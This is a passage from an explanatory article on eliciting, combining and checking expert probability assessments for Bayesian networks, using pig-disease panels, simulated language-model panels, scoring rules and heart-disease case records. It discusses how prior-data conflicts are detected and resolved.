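| Snivelling, infected upper airways | 0.20 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Snivelling, no such infection | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

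The answers varied widely. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, an earlier account of the study by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, reports that the most popular interval of width 0.1 contained only 27% to 47% of the answers to a question. The network's own expert was an outlier on snivelling, with both of his answers lower than every answer from the other countries.

His numbers may still have been right. He had worked on the network for more than two years and could ask about anything unclear, while the others first saw the questions at a single meeting. The earlier account also mentions that pigs' housing, feed and health may differ between countries. Pooling all the answers would have let the others outweigh the person who had thought about the questions longest, and the study does not show whether that would have improved the network.

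The experts agreed much more about the order of the probabilities than about their sizes. Van der Gaag and colleagues expected tear marks to be least likely in pigs without another infection, and increasingly likely in pigs with an intestinal infection, a respiratory infection, and both. Of the 29 experts who gave all four probabilities, 18 (62%) followed this order. For snivelling, 28 of 29 (97%) gave a probability at least as high for pigs with infected airways as for the others. The tear-mark result is more impressive, because four different numbers in random order would match the expected order only 4% of the time, while two would match half the time.

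The order of the questions cannot explain this. The questions followed the order of the table, so an expert had to raise the probability for the respiratory infection, lower it for the intestinal one and raise it again for both. In six of the 11 series that broke the expected order, the expert moved in the right direction each time but by the wrong amount, for example by lowering the probability too far for the intestinal infection.

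Van der Gaag and colleagues suggest agreeing on an order with the experts and then asking the questions in that order, ideally starting from at least one reliable number. This should prevent some violations, but it also makes the dominance check less informative, because an expert who gives a slightly higher number each time will pass.

Country C's experts gave much lower probabilities than the others for tear marks, and their mean for respiratory infection differed significantly from that of every other country. They may have given the complements of the requested probabilities because of a loose translation, or they may have known too little about a disease that did not exist in their country. The evidence for the first explanation is that a native speaker later checked a recording of the meeting and found that the moderator's translation was not always accurate.

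If everyone in the country's group had given complements, subtracting the group's four means from 1 should produce sensible probabilities. In the order of the table, the results are 0.79, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.57. The first three are much closer to the other countries' answers, but the order is now exactly backwards, with tear marks least likely in pigs that have both infections. The original means follow the expected order. This is evidence against the whole group having given complements, although the group was small and three of its four means were very close together. Only some of the experts could have misread the questions, which would help explain why the group's answers on respiratory infection varied so much.

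The answers about snivelling, which did not mention swine fever, were much less unusual. This is consistent with the experts being unfamiliar with the disease, but also with a bad translation of only the first four questions. Asking the experts again in writing could have shown which explanation was right.

Trimming helps with a few stray answers, but not with a misunderstanding shared by a whole group, such as the one in country C. For tear marks with no other infection, the mean of the 31 answers is 0.58. Removing the three highest and three lowest answers raises it only to 0.59, because the group of low answers is too large for the trim to remove. The median is 0.70, and the mean without country C is 0.65.

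Van der Gaag and colleagues also noticed that the first answers were very close together in some countries and far apart in others. One possible reason is that someone at the meeting said a scenario was quite likely. A private first round, as in IDEA, would have reduced this risk.

### Hiding, discussing or modelling disagreement

Six to eight government experts on water management or policy independently filled in the tables for the Solomon Islands network, and Chan and colleagues averaged the tables for use in the model. To show where the experts disagreed, the researchers calculated the median absolute deviation (the median distance between the answers and their median), which gives little weight to outliers.

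In one row, the experts judged how likely a river is to carry a lot of sediment after flooding and severe soil erosion. Their answers ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, but the median absolute deviation was zero because most of them said 1.00. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this statistic discarded two dissenting answers. The table entry was the average, which still included those answers. Using the median instead would have set the probability of low sediment to zero.

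For the lake panel, the median absolute deviation is 0.05 whether the dissenter says 0.80 or 0.30, but the standard deviation is 0.27 with an answer of 0.80 and 0.06 with an answer of 0.30. An analyst who reports a robust measure of spread should therefore also report the highest and lowest answers.

The measure still helped identify rows that needed attention. The Solomon Islands experts agreed most when all the parents influenced the outcome in the same direction, and least when parents had opposing effects or nobody knew much about one of them. In the table for household water supply, they disagreed most about rows in which the pipes leaked a lot. Chan and colleagues suggest extra monitoring for such cases.

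Disagreement can also trigger a discussion. The five experts in the Queensland influenza study by Sahin and colleagues were two epidemiologists, two infectious disease physicians and a climate scientist. They first judged the best, typical and worst cases independently. In the second round they saw the group's answers and the evidence, and a facilitator led a discussion of any difference above 20%. The 0.80 in the lake example would have been well over this threshold, so the second alga would have come up before anyone averaged the answers.

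Farr and colleagues propose keeping every answer and treating the differences as measurement error. In their model, each expert's probability is a noisy reading of a common true value. On the log-odds scale, expert i's expected answer for quantity j is

μⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where μⱼ is the common value and εᵢⱼ is that expert's deviation from it. The deviations for connected variables can be related, so a person's answer about one variable also provides information about another. The result is a distribution for each quantity, which shows how uncertain the combined opinion is.

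The model was applied to a network about how people find their way through airports, using a survey of 99 respondents. For effective wayfinding, the model and the average of the respondents' separate conclusions both gave about 0.755, while averaging their tables first gave 0.752. For the human factors that affect wayfinding, the model gave 0.715 and averaging gave 0.708. Because these central estimates are so close, the main benefit of the model is its measure of uncertainty.

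The analyst can also use the model to flag outliers by fitting it to every expert but one and calculating how probable the remaining expert's answer is under that fit, as with a leave-one-out residual. But the deviations in the model follow a normal distribution, so an extreme answer still pulls the estimate towards it unless the analyst changes the model.

Farr and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is misleading if all the experts share a bias. The assumption of a single true value is also doubtful in their example. They gave every respondent equal weight because wayfinding is a personal experience, and if people do differ, some of the variation is not error. The method is also hard to extend. The analysis covered only three of the network's 49 variables. The full version would have needed 107 parameters to describe the variation between respondents, but only 99 people had answered.

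### Language models as assessors

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in a table in minutes. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* tested their probabilities against the tables of 80 published networks. The researchers gave each model a network's structure and descriptions of its variables, and asked for every row of every table. They either asked about each state separately and rescaled the answers, or asked for the whole row at once.

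The simplest baseline was a uniform table, which gives every state in a row the same probability. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all came closer to the published tables than the uniform table did, whichever of the two ways they were asked. Asking about each state separately worked better for seven of the eight models. When the researchers replaced the variables' names with unrelated ones, the answers were only slightly better than random numbers, so the models were using the content of the questions.

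Two models designed for longer reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their makers' ordinary models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1 and worst on networks with less certain outcomes, which suggests overconfidence. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also describes the numbers that language models give directly as often inaccurate and overconfident. All the models in the 80-network study date from 2024 or 2025, so the rankings may not hold for newer ones.

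A uniform table would be a very poor substitute for the ecologist's numbers, so beating one is a low standard. The researchers also could not rule out that the published networks were in the models' training data. The repository that supplied the networks includes artificially generated tables as well as tables from experts, so a close match does not always mean that a model's probabilities were accurate about the world.

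The study then combined the models' answers with data. If a model gives state i a probability of qᵢ and the records contain cᵢ cases of that state, the updated probability is

(αqᵢ + cᵢ)/(α + total cases in the row),

where α is the number of cases the model's answer counts for. Suppose a model gives a bloom a probability of 0.30, and the only recorded summer in that row had a bloom. If α is 5, the result is 0.42. If α is 0.1, it is 0.94. In a row with no records, the model's answer stays at 0.30 whatever α is.

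For the 80 networks, the researchers drew simulated cases from the published tables. They usually set α to a very small value, 1 divided by the number of cases, so the language models mattered mostly in rows with no data. Combining the language models with data worked better than combining a uniform table with data, especially with 3 to 30 cases, and still helped with 1,000. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best.

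The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o's answers improved predictions on nine real datasets, including one on who survived the Titanic. They tried two network structures: one that a program had learned from the full training data, and a simple one in which the outcome is the only parent. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Cases used for the tables | Learned structure, data only | Learned structure, data and GPT-4o | Simple structure, data only | Simple structure, data and GPT-4o |
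|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All training cases | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's tables without any data scored 0.57 and 0.61, against 0.50 for random guessing. The improvement was statistically significant across three language models with 10 or 20 cases, but not with all the cases. For the simple structure with all the cases, the improvement came entirely from the Titanic data, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.55. Without it, the average would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.75. GPT-4o was therefore most useful when data were scarce, which is also when analysts usually turn to experts.

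An analyst could add a language model to the lake panel as one more assessor. The ecologists should give their private estimates before they see its answers. If the model's estimates for a row then differ greatly from the panel's, the analyst has a reason to ask about that row again.

### A simulated panel

A single language model can also simulate a panel of experts. In *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, Rahul and Chowdhury (2026) built an eight-variable network about whether people in India intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 100 people, including a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh and a 32-year-old software engineer from Bengaluru. The same model then answered as each person for every row of the probability tables. This took 8,601 requests and about two hours, and cost about $6.

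For each entry, a program removed the highest 10% and lowest 10% of the answers, averaged the remaining 80 and rescaled the row. Rahul and Chowdhury trimmed the answers to limit the effect of invented or extreme ones. They did not compare the trimmed mean with an ordinary mean, so their study cannot show whether trimming made the table more accurate.

They then drew 100,000 simulated cases from the finished network and re-estimated the tables from them. They call this a refinement, but the cases contain only information that was already in the tables, so the new tables can differ from the old ones only through random variation.

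Rahul and Chowdhury checked the network against 11 statements from theories of health behaviour, and report that it was consistent with seven. The text and the results table are inconsistent about which of the others failed. Agreement with the theories is also weak evidence about customers, because the language model had probably learned the theories from its training data. Rahul and Chowdhury acknowledge that they have not compared the network with real people's behaviour, and recommend surveying people next.

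### Shared errors and trimming

A panel of 100 is valuable only if its members make different mistakes. If the errors of n assessors all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent assessors. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is worth about 2.0 independent assessors. Five human experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.3.

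These correlations are only examples, since Rahul and Chowdhury did not measure how strongly their simulated people's errors were related. The errors are probably highly correlated, because one model invented all 100 people and generated all their answers. If the model is wrong about Ayurvedic medicine, changing the person's age or occupation will probably not correct the error. In the study of 80 networks, asking the same model up to five times made no meaningful difference to the overall results, although the study used a setting that keeps repeated answers similar.

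Trimming cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares, because the error also affects the middle answers, which trimming keeps. It works best against isolated errors, such as a reversed probability in one reply, but it removes 20 answers whether or not any are wrong.

Trimming can also remove real differences between people. Suppose 90% of customers have a 0.20 probability of consulting an Ayurvedic doctor and the other 10% have a probability of 0.80. The population average is 0.26. If the 100 simulated people matched this pattern exactly, trimming the ten highest and ten lowest values would remove the entire minority, and the average would fall to 0.20.

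An analyst can keep the trimmed answers and look for patterns in them. If they come from different simulated people each time and have no sensible explanation, they are probably noise. If the same kind of person is trimmed in row after row, the program may be removing a minority's view. Rahul and Chowdhury suggest using models from several companies, which could make the errors less similar, although models that learned from much of the same text may still share mistakes. Asking the simulated panel some seed questions with known answers would be a more direct test.

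## Checking assessments against recorded cases

Even a few recorded outcomes can expose a wrong entry. Suppose the lake's managers had used the original table, with 0.80 for high nutrients and still water, and the next three summers of that kind had no bloom. If 0.80 were right, the chance of three such summers without a bloom would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The analyst would have had good reason to question the entry, even without a filling rule or a holistic judgment. But such summers are rare in this lake, and records are more useful where cases arrive quickly, as in a hospital.

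### The heart disease study

*Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013; first presented in 1989) compared doctors' assessments with the babies who later arrived at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The hospital received about 200 newborns with suspected congenital heart disease each year. Its doctors had to make a first diagnosis over the telephone so that treatment could start before the baby travelled.

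Three paediatric cardiologists considered 27 diseases and 24 questions, each with two to five possible answers. For each disease, they agreed on a range for the percentage of babies who would have each finding, which produced 999 independent assessments. The researchers did not tell them how sure to be that the true percentage lay within the range.

The researchers then collected 200 cases, recording what the referring doctors reported by telephone. The hospital later established each diagnosis with an ultrasound scan or a catheter test.

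| Disease | Finding | Assessment | Babies with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart | main problem is heart failure | 90–95% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hypoplastic left heart | grunting | 30–40% | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Aortic stenosis | main problem is heart failure | 90–95% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Non-urgent heart disease | main problem is a murmur without symptoms | 100% | 11 of 21 (52%) |

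The assessments for hypoplastic left heart, in which the left side of the heart is underdeveloped, were very good, but those for non-urgent heart disease failed badly. The cardiologists had ruled out every main problem except a murmur for non-urgent heart disease, yet 10 of the 21 babies had a different main problem.

### Scoring the assessments

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if experts can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a higher expected penalty. Some authors use rewards instead of penalties, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, so it is important to check whether a high score is good or bad.

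Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull used the Brier score,

B = ½ × Σ(eᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and eᵢ is 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others. For a yes/no question, this is the squared difference between the probability of "yes" and the outcome. An ecologist who believes a bloom has a probability of 0.70 can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.70 and 0.30 for saying 1. With the absolute difference instead of the square, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the ecologist would do better by exaggerating. The absolute difference is therefore not proper. The logarithmic score, −ln(p) for the answer that occurred, is strictly proper but gives an infinite penalty if an expert assigns 0 to something that happens.

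The researchers rescaled the midpoints of the ranges for each question to add up to 1, then scored them. The average Brier score over 3,944 questions was 0.12, and the averages for individual diseases ranged from 0.08 to 0.22.

Some findings are hard to predict even with the right probabilities, so a high score does not always mean a poor assessment. The researchers therefore compared each score with the score expected if the assessed probabilities were right, ½ × (1 − Σpᵢ²). For grunting in hypoplastic left heart, the midpoint of 0.35 has an expected score of 0.228, and the actual average for the 19 babies is 0.233. For the main problem in non-urgent heart disease, the expected score is 0 and the actual average is 0.476.

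An average actual score above the expected average suggests that the probabilities are too extreme, while a lower one suggests that they are too cautious. But this comparison misses errors in answers of 0.50, because their Brier score is always 0.25, even if every baby has the finding.

### What calibration can show

The researchers also grouped the assessments by size. Of 297 possible findings to which the cardiologists had given a probability between 41% and 50%, 131 (44%) occurred. The cardiologists were generally well calibrated, though somewhat overconfident. The clearest problem was with findings they had given a probability of zero. Of 3,210 such findings, 74 (2.3%) occurred.

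A group of entries can be well calibrated even when individual entries are wrong. For example, if an expert gives 0.45 for two equally common findings whose true frequencies are 0.20 and 0.70, the errors cancel out.

To test one entry, the analyst needs repeated cases in the same row, and even then the test is weak. If the lake's corrected entry of 0.20 is right, 20 summers in that row will have between one and seven blooms about 96% of the time, so an observed rate anywhere from 5% to 35% would be unsurprising. Entries of 0 and 1 are exceptions, because a single correctly recorded case can disprove them.

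### Turning a range into imagined cases

To combine an assessment with records, the analyst has to decide how much evidence it is worth. In the heart disease study, the researchers treated each range as one standard error on either side of the midpoint, which means a chance of about two in three that it contains the true frequency. The implied sample size is then

n = m(1 − m)/h²,

where m is the midpoint and h is half the width of the range. For grunting in hypoplastic left heart, n = 0.35 × 0.65/0.05² = 91. The assessment is worth about 91 imagined babies, 32 of whom grunted. Adding the 19 real babies, seven of whom grunted, gives 39 out of 110, or 0.355. For a question with more than two answers, the researchers calculated n for each answer and used the smallest.

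The result depends heavily on how the analyst interprets the range. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, ask for limits that the expert is virtually certain the value lies between, and treat them as a 99% range. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 then counts as 24 imagined cases, compared with four under the one-standard-error interpretation. This is a good reason to ask experts how confident they are in their ranges, as in the four-point order.

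A range of 0 to 0 or 100% to 100% implies an infinite sample, so no number of real cases could change it. All five answers about the main problem in non-urgent heart disease had such ranges. After seeing that about 2% of the "impossible" findings occurred, the researchers proposed treating every zero as a range of 0 to 4%. By the formula above, that range is equivalent to 49 imagined cases, about one of which had the finding.

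Narrow ranges also make learning slow. In aortic stenosis, the range for the probability of heart failure as the main problem was narrow enough to carry as much weight as 69 imagined babies. Two of the four real babies did not have heart failure as their main problem. That would happen only about 2% of the time if the assessed probability of 0.945 were right, but the update lowered it only to 0.929.

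### How surprising are the records?

Suppose the ecologist gives a range of about 0.07 to 0.33 around the corrected 0.20 for high nutrients and still water. This assessment is equivalent to 0.20 × 0.80/0.126² ≈ 10 imagined summers, two of them with blooms. A regional monitoring programme recorded 15 real summers with these conditions, from this lake and several similar ones, and nine had a bloom.

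The imagined summers correspond to a beta distribution for the true frequency, with α = 2 and β = 8. From this, the analyst can calculate the probability of each possible count k in N real summers:

P(k) = C(N, k) × B(α + k, β + N − k)/B(α, β),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k summers from N, and B is the beta function. Adding the probabilities for 9 to 15 blooms gives 0.024. Records this extreme would therefore be rare if the assessment and its range were sound.

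The updated mean is (2 + 9)/(10 + 15) = 11/25, or 0.44. The next table shows how both results depend on the number of imagined cases.

| Imagined summers behind the 0.20 | Chance of nine or more blooms in 15 | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| unlimited (0.20 treated as exact) | 0.001 | 0.20 |

When the records conflict with the ecologist's entry, greater confidence in the entry makes the records more surprising but also means they change it less. An analyst who looked only for large changes after updating would therefore miss the most serious conflicts.

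In *bayprior*, Penn (2026) describes a software package for clinical trials that can do these calculations. It fits a beta distribution to an expert's mean and standard deviation, then uses a normal approximation to test it against data. For the lake it would give a p-value of 0.022, below the package's default threshold of 0.05. As with residuals, the analyst should choose the threshold before seeing the records. The package also reports four other measures of conflict, but all five depend on the same two means and spreads, so they are not independent evidence.

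Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, describe a test that goes through the cases one at a time. It adds up the logarithmic scores for one row, subtracts the total expected if the probabilities are right, and divides by the standard deviation. Results above 1.96 deserve suspicion. If the lake's entry stays fixed at 0.20, the result is

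(9 − 3)/√(15 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 3.87.

The package instead updates the probabilities after each case, so an early error counts for less as the network learns.

### The same tests on a second heart network

*Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) applied this kind of test to another network from Great Ormond Street. The network covered six conditions that make newborn babies look blue, and required 230 numbers in 114 rows. The 168 available cases provided enough information to test 21 of those rows.

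In three of the 21 rows, a vague starting distribution would have predicted the cases better than the expert's assessments did. The test results for these rows were 2.44, 2.30 and 1.84, so only two exceeded 1.96. Even if every assessment were right, about one of the 21 results would exceed 1.96 by chance.

The highest result was for babies with lung disease. The expert had given a probability of 0.70 that such a baby would be sick, with a range of 0.50 to 0.90, but the referring doctors reported only 6 of 16 as sick. The expert's assessment carried as much weight as about four cases, so the update moved the probability to 0.44, most of the way to the observed rate. The vague distribution predicted these cases only slightly better than the expert's.

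Learning from the cases improved the diagnoses. The network's most likely disease was correct for 110 of the 168 babies when it updated its tables after each case, and for 99 when it kept the expert's original numbers. The hospital's doctors diagnosed 114 correctly.

### Before accepting the update

The lake's updated probability of 0.44 is a compromise between the ecologist's estimate of 0.20 and the observed frequency of 0.60. That is reasonable if the ecologist's estimate was a little too low and the 15 summers had unusually many blooms. But if the ecologist and the monitoring programme define a bloom differently, 0.44 is wrong under both definitions.

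The updated distribution does not reveal the conflict. Walter and Coolen (2016) explain in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* that this kind of update averages out the disagreement and can create a false sense of certainty. In the lake example, the standard deviation falls from 0.121 before the update to 0.097 after it. If the ecologist had said 0.60, with the same ten imagined summers, the records would have matched her assessment perfectly, and the updated standard deviation would have been almost the same, at 0.096.

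Walter and Coolen propose updating a whole set of starting distributions. For example, the analyst could give the 0.20 the weight of anywhere from 5 to 20 imagined summers. The nine blooms then give updated probabilities from 0.37 to 0.50, whereas three blooms in 15 summers would give 0.20 whatever the weight. The analyst can therefore recognise a conflict by the wide spread of results.

The number chosen for the table can also affect a decision. With 0.20, the lake's overall probability of a bloom is 0.122. With 0.44 it is 0.144, and with 0.60 it is 0.158. Managers who act when this probability exceeds 0.15 would act only if they used 0.60, the number from the records alone.

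The analyst should therefore discuss the conflict with the ecologist and check the records, because the cause may be a mistake, a difference in definitions or a real exception. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) mentions correcting the data and choosing a new starting distribution, and notes that the conflict may not matter if there are enough data to outweigh the assessment. Evans and colleagues suggest a weaker starting distribution. Giving the ecologist's 0.20 the weight of two summers instead of ten would give 0.55. But weakening the starting distribution automatically favours the records, so the analyst first needs a reason to believe them.

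### Rows with no cases

Many rows have too few recorded cases for a proper test. *Bayesian network approach to multinomial parameter learning using data and expert judgments* (Zhou, Fenton and Neil, 2014) points out that when the network is large, even large datasets are likely to leave many entries without observations.

The overall frequency of recorded blooms is only a weak test of the table. Over 40 summers, the lake's original table predicts about 7.0 blooms and the corrected table predicts 4.9. That count typically varies by about two blooms from one 40-year period to another by chance, so the records would probably not have revealed the faulty 0.80.

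Experts' rankings of probabilities can help when there are few recorded cases. Zhou and colleagues let experts say, for example, that one state in a row is more likely than another, and combined these statements with the data. In a network for predicting software defects, 20 cases and a few such statements gave about the same accuracy as 320 cases with the standard method. However, this result does not show whether the statements were correct, and they matter most in the rows with the least data.

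### When the records are wrong

A mismatch can also come from faults in the records. In the first heart disease study, the cardiologists judged what specialists would find at the hospital, but the data were telephone reports from doctors who were not heart specialists. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull thought this might explain some of the apparent overconfidence and planned to repeat the comparison with the hospital's own findings.

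The 1993 network dealt with this by giving the true finding and the reported finding separate variables. For one sign of an enlarged heart chamber, the expert estimated that reports would miss 10% of real cases and wrongly mention the sign in 5% of babies without it. If 10% of babies with a disease have the sign, the expected share of positive reports is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135.

An analyst who compared the reports directly with 0.10 would expect too few.

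The way cases enter the records can distort them even more. Great Ormond Street saw only babies whom other doctors had referred. For the lake, suppose the monitoring staff record every summer with a bloom but only one in six without, because they mostly visit after complaints about green water. A true frequency of 0.20 would then appear as

0.20/(0.20 + 0.80/6) = 0.60,

exactly the rate in the 15 recorded summers. More records collected in the same way would make the wrong number look more certain.

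O'Flynn, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment for canine periodontal disease using a hybrid causal Bayesian network*, met this problem in 9.5 million veterinary records. Only 0.08% of the dogs had a record of bad breath, compared with 39% in a survey of the owners of about 2,600 dogs. Vets had probably left bad breath out of most records, though the two groups of dogs may also have differed. If an expert's estimate of 0.39 had been given the weight of 100 imagined dogs, updating it with the veterinary records would have reduced it to less than 0.001. The researchers instead used the survey to correct the veterinary data, and experts' judgments to correct biased records of dental hygiene.

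Their data also suggested that dogs with good dental hygiene were more likely to have a bacterial film on their teeth. O'Flynn and colleagues rejected this link because it was clinically implausible and the hygiene data were sparse. This was reasonable, but an analyst who rejected every record that contradicted the experts could not use the records to find the experts' mistakes. Analysts should therefore check how staff collected and coded the records before comparing them with the table, which makes it harder to dismiss only the records that disagree with it.
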